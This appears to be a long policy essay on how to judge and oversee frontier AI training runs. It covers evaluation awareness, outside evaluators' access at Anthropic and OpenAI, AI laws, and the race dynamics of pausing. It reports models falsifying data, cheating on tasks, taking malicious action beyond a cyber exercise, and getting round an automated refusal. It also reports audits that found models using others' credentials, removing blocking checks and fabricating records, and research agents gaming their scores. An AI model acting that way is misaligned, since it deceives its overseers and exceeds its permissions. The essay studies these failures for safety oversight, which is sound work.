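A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for it, *EvalDetectBench*, because it could invalidate the test results that safety frameworks depend on. The usual way to detect evaluation awareness is to search the model's chain of thought for remarks about being in a test.

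Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings. Astra rarely misbehaved. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was in a test in 50.6% of samples. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

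More runs would not solve this problem. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained what harm bad data would do. Ordinarily, zero failures in 20,000 runs would justify 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 6,700. But that calculation assumes that real situations resemble the test, and evaluation awareness casts doubt on that assumption.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models said they thought they were being tested in 57% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Their success seemed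 to depend on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) found the opposite effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt models into cheating, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it covers a single task. Still, if awareness of being tested makes some models look better and others look worse,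 testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

A bad result can be ambiguous too. In AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests, Astra took malicious action against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much less alarming. But other companies' models have wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before doing things they weren't supposed to.

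Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested affects results less than it might seem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and Sol, it flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The difference remained after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested.

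This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, a model may recognise a test without saying so, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in its internal activity. Second, OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra's case. The monitor may therefore have missed more misbehaviour, which could explain part of the improvement, though probably not all of it. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training, an automated reviewer refused a request and OpenAI watched what the model did next. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

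METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found this reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra came out ten weeks later and misbehaved much less. It may well be better aligned, as OpenAI believes, but these results would look similar if it had become better at passing tests.

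### What a passed test is worth

The value of a test depends on how many dangerous models it misses, how many safe ones it wrongly flags, and how common dangerous models are. Nobody knows these rates for frontier models, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models (5%) are dangerous to train further, and that a test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The right-hand column shows the results if the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models.

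| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 30 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| **Share of passing models that are dangerous** | **1.2%** | **3.4%** |
| Dangerous models flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Safe models flagged | 95 | 95 |
| **Share of flagged models that are dangerous** | **30%** | **17%** |

Passing the better test reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1.2%, but passing the weaker one reduces it only to 3.4%. A developer might not notice if models learned to recognise the test and its detection rate halved, because the share of models that passed would rise from 86.5% to 88.5%, which would look like a small improvement in safety.

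The burden of proof then matters more than the test. Suppose that a regulator can stop training only by showing that a model is probably dangerous. Even with the better test, a flagged model has only a 30% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator can't meet that standard and training continues. Now suppose that, with the same test and models, the developer has to show that the chance of danger is below 1%. A model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so the developer can't meet that standard and training stops.

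A second test could help a lot. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, only about 0.3% of the models that passed both would be dangerous. But if the ten dangerous models that passed the first test also passed the second, the figure would be 1.3%, slightly worse than before, because the second test would remove only safe models. Such shared errors are a concern with AI monitors and evaluations, since a model that recognises one artificial setting is likely to recognise another.

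### Whether AI can improve the evidence

AI might help to fix both the models and the tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and used a separate evaluator's score to choose its next method. The agents never saw the test questions.

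The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on an extra test the agents had not known about, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the faults. This comparison favours the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a company could afford to run many agents.

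A more relevant experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If this continued to work, each generation of models could help align the next.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. They admit that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. They also did not check whether the corrections would survive extensive RL on other tasks. This is the most important gap for a decision about further training, because developers often want to do more RL next.

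The agents also need a fault that somebody already knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the most important parts of alignment research lack such a measure. Researchers have to judge whether good behaviour in a test is evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and how far several pieces of evidence share the same weakness. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, so training AI on human approval would teach it to produce work that looks right, and the remaining mistakes would be the ones reviewers were least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that automated research could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous model even if no AI was trying to sabotage the research.

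These two papers are compatible. AI can probably correct many known faults quickly, which is useful. It could also raise every alignment score a company tracks without helping anyone tell whether those scores measure alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a direct attempt to find out. In November, the research group agreed to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception and reward hacking.

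### What should happen when the evidence is missing

Weak tests handicap the company as much as they would a regulator. OpenAI's leadership learned no more about Astra's alignment from Apollo's results than an official would have.

Insiders have more evidence than test scores. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes watching models during training and everyday use, and giving AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for faults. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records. This evidence is valuable, but a company could show it to a regulator, and some of it comes from reading the models' reasoning, which is becoming less informative.

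The more important disagreement is therefore about whether to stop or proceed by default when nobody can show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. OpenAI has done both. In August it kept many Astra workloads paused until they met its new security requirements. Astra had also become harder to monitor, but OpenAI released it to the public in September because it kept to restrictions better than Sol had in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The difference is understandable, because OpenAI knew how to meet the security requirements within weeks, whereas nobody knows how to restore monitorability, so stopping might have meant stopping indefinitely.

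That is the best argument against making developers prove safety, because if no available test can provide the proof, the rule amounts to a ban. In the illustrative example, even the better test would hold up 95 safe models for every 40 dangerous ones. However, a company can restart a run that it stopped by mistake, but it may not be able to undo the damage from one that it should have stopped. A developer could reduce the delay caused by caution by taking smaller steps when the evidence is weak, such as a shorter run in a better-isolated cluster, since it is easier to test whether a barrier holds than what a model would try to do.

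The default also affects how good the tests become. If training continues until somebody proves danger, a developer gains nothing commercially from a test that detects more. If training must wait for proof of safety, the developer has good reason to invest in better tests, provided it can't meet the standard by choosing easier ones.

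## Whether outsiders can check and enforce the criteria

Requiring a developer to prove that a training run is safe achieves little if only the developer can check the proof. The public can read companies' safety frameworks, the system cards published with new models, and redacted versions of some risk reports. Evaluators such as METR see more, usually under confidentiality agreements. A few governments can demand documents, but hardly anyone outside a company can stop a training run.

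### What the published frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, compares the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

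A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others checked the scores. More important criteria counted for more, and each of the four groups of criteria made up a quarter of the total.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

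| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifying risks** | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| **Analysing risks and setting limits** | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| **Reducing risks** | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| **Governance** | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The right-hand column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. Its total would be 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve their governance a lot by adopting practices already in use. For instance, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, although auditing is an established practice. Analysing risks is harder, since even the best practices combined reach only 39%, and no company scored 25% or more on defining the risk it would accept.

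The most important finding for decisions about training is that most companies keep discretion over whether to pause development. They also often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto.

The low totals partly reflect an ambitious benchmark. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. A bigger limitation is that they scored companies' written policies rather than their actions. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in their scoring, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

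xAI's conduct shows how far the two can differ. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. A draft of its framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. Anyone who checked Grok 4 against the final text alone would have found no threshold for it to cross.

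### What an outside body would need to see

Before a training run starts, an outside body would need the company's plans and forecasts for it. During the run, it would need the model's unedited chain of thought and checkpoints to test, including versions that don't refuse dangerous requests. It would also need the RL tasks, the safety case, and the monitoring system's alerts with a record of how staff responded. With these, it could check, for example, whether a cluster the company describes as isolated has no route to the internet.

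Outside evaluators already get some access to models and internal information. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's June 2026 evaluation, along with a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought and written answers to questions about risk. But the model was already finished, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

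Outside reviewers need much more access to confirm a company's safety argument than to find a gap in it. For Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research also relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says Anthropic had shared some of this evidence, partly through other projects. Without seeing the rest, METR could still show that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

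Testing a working system reveals problems that no document would. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The later exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses that the company had missed. Both companies had good reason to find these faults themselves, so this is strong evidence that outsiders can add to a company's own checks.

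### Who has been let in

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and its finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

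Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees staff-level access to its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

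| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | A set question for each assessor, such as misbehaviour in the largest RL run |
| **Systems** | Company laptops, office space, and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records, but not the staff's messaging system |
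| **Employees** | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Limited; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| **Publication** | No prior approval; Anthropic may remove material in listed categories | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| **Power to stop a run** | None announced | None announced |

Anthropic's arrangement is much closer than OpenAI's to what the two chief executives promised. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo stay for four months and Transluce stays for six weeks, with a second, longer Transluce visit planned for early 2027. OpenAI says METR's scope is narrower than METR's own proposal, which was for a broad survey of misalignment. thezvi points out that none of the four outside groups is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main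 purpose of Amodei's proposal.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Without these conversations, assessors will miss things they didn't know to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

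Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were more critical. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly abandon. thezvi notes that the dismissals, reportedly over how the three shared information with outside collaborators, may also discourage other employees from talking to assessors. The three have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their complaint.

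### Who pays and who may publish

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice.

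Goodfire's ties to AI developers also complicate its role as an outside checker. OpenAI discussed buying it for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic had invested $1 million in it a year earlier, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays The Information's reporting. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, but its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than to an inspector.

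METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it does need their permission to return for further evaluations.

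UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture from METR's reports, but METR may say what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

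The October terms would have made a difference to METR's November report on how fast Anthropic was progressing. That study began earlier under separate terms, and Anthropic redacted the causes of the speedup, partly because they were commercially sensitive. The reported grounds for removing material under the October terms don't include commercial sensitivity. A good test of the arrangement will be whether Anthropic keeps to this shorter list when METR finds something valuable to a competitor.

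OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is less generous. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is unfortunate because the public knows least about those models.

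### Who may halt a run

Amodei's list of tasks for evaluators includes checking, reporting and assessing, but not stopping anything. An evaluator who sees a dangerous run can warn the company and eventually the public. Apollo will publish two reports from a four-month engagement, but OpenAI's September incident required a decision within minutes.

It isn't obvious that evaluators should have a veto. Six people would be responsible for delays costing millions of dollars, and a company that feared their veto would presumably admit fewer evaluators or show them less. A more sensible rule could require evaluators to alert a public authority immediately and leave the decision to it. The authority would need the power to block training, as Amodei proposes, and the United States has no such authority.

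### What the laws cover

Most existing rules require developers to disclose things. They start from the release of a model and reach training only indirectly.

| Rule | Reach into training | Who sets the standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026) | Partial: duties on risk cover the development of models meant for the European market | EU law and a code of practice, but companies define acceptable risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal from the market |
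| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Indirect: the published framework must cover internal use | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Indirect, as in California | The developer, with a new state office supervising | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **California, SB 813** (as drafted in 2025) | Only if a certifier examines training | Private certifiers that the state approves | Loss of the certificate and of some protection from lawsuits |
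| **California, AB 1405** (as drafted in 2025) | None: it concerns auditors | The state, for auditors only | None for developers |
| **White House Accord** (September 2026) | Possible: it covers companies' internal controls | The companies, with outside auditors | None in law |

Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes all three as transparency bills. A transparency law gives outsiders more information, but it doesn't let an official refuse permission for a training run.

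The European rules give outsiders the most power to check and enforce the criteria. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, which it may learn before training ends. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model itself. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable. But the Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the European market. The company could still keep training it, and the Act might not cover a model that is used only internally and never offered in Europe. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers, though it had held them for only four months.

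California's law covers a large developer only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the duties for each model depend on that model's size. Kaplan's figures suggest that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that threshold. The law's $1 million fine is also weak, and matters mainly for the embarrassment it causes. For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, it equals about 26 minutes of revenue, whereas the European maximum of 3% equals about 11 days.

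Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one company promises to stop a run if its monitoring is "inadequate" and another promises to stop within 30 minutes of an alert it can't explain. If both take two and a half hours to stop after such an alert, only the second has clearly broken its promise. A law like this works much better if someone other than the developer decides how specific the promise must be.

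The White House Accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, but it has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Those commitments are weaker than Altman's promise of employee-like access, and thezvi suspects that is why OpenAI cited the Accord.

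Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before deployment and fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. The fine would be large enough for developers to notice, but the bill would ban only the deployment of untested models. The Casar–Sanders bill to outlaw superintelligence would go further. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

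### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers have long known far more about their designs than regulators do, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees decided for the government whether the company's work met the rules, while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to them.

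The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it to act gently and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. It could act on a single sensor's reading, and in both crashes a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

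An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 described how the knowledge had stayed inside Boeing. A company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay that Boeing's own analysis classed as potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure.

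The design changed after the regulator had formed a view of it, which is the part most relevant to AI. A model in training changes constantly, so any outside check needs both a rule about which changes the company must report and evaluators who can see unreported changes.

The senior leaders who can veto a run under OpenAI's September guidelines are in a similar position to Boeing's authorised employees, because the company they judge also employs them. METR's staff are not in that position, because METR employs them and donors pay for their work. But METR can't refuse anything. The FAA could refuse to certify the MAX, although it knew too little about the aircraft. Anthropic's evaluators are well informed but have no such power.

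Most of aviation's technical standards don't carry over to AI. The FAA had rules limiting how likely a dangerous failure could be, based on decades of accident records, and Boeing still got a faulty design past it. An AI regulator would have neither such rules nor such records. The reforms Congress made in December 2020 are easier to copy. They require the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and they ban managers from interfering with those employees.

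### What bank examiners can and cannot do

Amodei offers banking as a precedent. American regulators have kept examiners permanently inside the largest banks. By law, these examiners can see a bank's records and question its staff. The bank can't make them leave or limit their questions, and their agency can order it to stop a dangerous practice. Banks pay fees that fund much of this work, but they can't withhold the money from an examiner who criticises them. The agencies also rotate leading examiners and make senior ones wait a year before joining a bank they supervised.

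Even this system misses things. In 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion while the bank's main regulator had about 65 examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to them. METR has six people at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compares the two cases and argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He seems right about a full audit, but the three-week exercises suggest that one or two people can find serious faults if they choose their target well.

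When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had recorded many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners who know about a problem and have the power to act may still hesitate, so an AI authority would need deadlines for fixing problems and consequences for missing them.

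Several features of bank supervision would work well for AI evaluation: a legal right of access, a broad remit, rotation of examiners, and an agency that can act on what they find. Secrecy would work badly, because AI evaluators have no regulator behind them and publication is almost the only pressure they can apply. Bank regulators keep their examinations confidential partly because bad news can start a run on a bank. Bank examiners also have agreed measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against its losses, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe to train further.

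### Whether companies would comply only on paper

A company can satisfy most disclosure rules by writing a document. thezvi complains that nobody has explained what would give force to Amodei's proposed audits or his risk reports. A risk report could be accurate and still leave out whatever the company would rather not discuss.

Employee-like access makes it harder for a company to mislead an evaluator, who can compare what the company writes with what it does. OpenAI's safety case for its September run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. A regulator reading the safety case would have had to take this on trust, but an evaluator with access to the system could have tested it by trying to connect from inside. The company would also have to keep its account consistent across hundreds of employees, some of whom the evaluator would talk to informally. This advantage largely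 disappears if the company chooses whom the evaluator may talk to.

Giving outside evaluators access creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have a reason to limit what evaluators can copy, but much less reason to limit whom they can question.

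Lawsuits can reveal facts that a company has chosen not to publish, because a court can order it to hand over records. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The Federal Trade Commission, which can also demand documents, has opened an inquiry into the industry. A company that expects to defend its conduct in court has good reason to make its safety measures work in practice, because its records could show that staff ignored its written framework.

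But fear of lawsuits also makes people careful about what they write down. A company might make vaguer promises, or have its lawyers investigate an incident so that the findings are legally privileged. Anthropic may remove privileged information from METR's reports, so the most damaging findings could stay out of public view even under the better of the two arrangements. METR could say only that privileged information was missing. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report the basic facts of an incident (what the model did, what it reached and when staff stopped it) whether or not lawyers were involved.

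## What happens if some developers or countries do not take part

An evaluator inside Anthropic can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but cannot see what a developer that made no promises is doing. If only careful developers accept binding safety criteria, careless ones may take the lead, and the criteria could make the world less safe.

### Why caution is costly for one company alone

In an invented example, two developers share a market worth 10 points, and each decides whether to pause or continue a training run. If both make the same choice, each gets 5 points, but if only one continues, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Continuing also risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry, so each developer that continues lowers both developers' scores by 2 points on average.

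| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A continues** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 points by pausing and 6 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both continue and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

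Each developer gains 1 point by continuing, whatever the other does, so a penalty will make them pause if it averages more than 1 point. Suppose a regulator fines developers 4 points for continuing and catches half of those that do. The average fine is 2 points, and both developers pause. If the regulator catches only one in five, the average fine is 0.8 points and both continue, so a rule that is harder to check needs a larger penalty.

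The developers might both pause without a regulator if they face this choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Suppose each promises to pause for as long as the other does. A developer that breaks its promise gains 1 point in that round but loses 4 points in every later round, because its rival stops pausing too. This works only if the later rounds matter. A developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead, perhaps because the model could build its own successors, has little reason to keep its promise.

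Whether a developer pauses also depends on how much of the danger it creates falls on itself. In the example, a developer gains 3 points of market share by continuing. If it expected to lose more than 3 points from its own accidents, it would pause even if its rival didn't. But developers can disagree about how much they would lose, and the one that thinks the danger is smallest will tend to continue furthest.

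OpenAI faced this choice in September, when it accepted the drawbacks of pausing without knowing how careful its rivals were. It now argues that shared standards would stop caution from putting a company at a disadvantage. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that Anthropic, too, had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

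Caution can have commercial benefits too. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works better for a company in the lead, although staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

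### How far apart the developers are

Google kept releasing models quickly in the autumn of 2026. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap.

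But Anthropic and OpenAI also released models in November, so the autumn was not simply a competition between companies that held back and companies that didn't.

Amodei says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by public release. ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models internal for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

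The gap would probably be larger if Chinese developers could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also copy published methods and buy training tasks more cheaply once the tasks are no longer new.

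| Gap | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Between leading American companies** | Rarely more than a few months | Amodei |
| **Chinese models behind American ones, by public release** | About 7 months on average | Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk |
| **The same, allowing for unreleased models** | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
| **Chinese models if they could not follow American ones** | 13 to 14 months | ChinaTalk, based partly on IFP |
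| **Open-weight models, which anyone can download, behind the best models of any kind** | About 3 months on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 |

The figure for open-weight models is more than a year old and predates the acceleration of 2026. The estimate for distillation rests on little direct evidence, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The gap also varies by field, which averages don't show. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. A small gap there is a concern because agentic coding matters for both cyberattacks and automating AI research.

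### The case that binding criteria help the careless

The argument against accepting external safety criteria when others do not is that the criteria slow only the developers that accept them. Others would catch up, and they are likely to be less careful or to have worse intentions. Whoever then built the most powerful AI would gain military and economic power that nobody could easily take away.

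American technology executives have made this case for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Transformer notes that the people making this argument also benefit from it. According to Lawfare, fear of Chinese dominance spread when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, because until then no Chinese company had seemed able to match the leading American models.

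Amodei accepts much of this argument but rejects its conclusion about regulation. According to The Indian Express, he thinks American companies should not slow down on their own if Chinese developers can keep advancing. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI.

Within the United States, Meta or xAI could also overtake companies that joined a voluntary agreement if they stayed out of it. A federal law would bind Meta and xAI too, but it would have much less power over a company that trains its models in China.

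### How much slowing the lead allows

Epoch estimates that the United States leads China by seven months. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of that, so it could not have put China ahead by itself. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but even one year is longer than Epoch's estimate and about as long as the 13 to 14 months that might separate the two countries if China could not follow American work. If the United States alone slowed down by two years, it would probably lose its lead on either estimate, unless it also slowed China.

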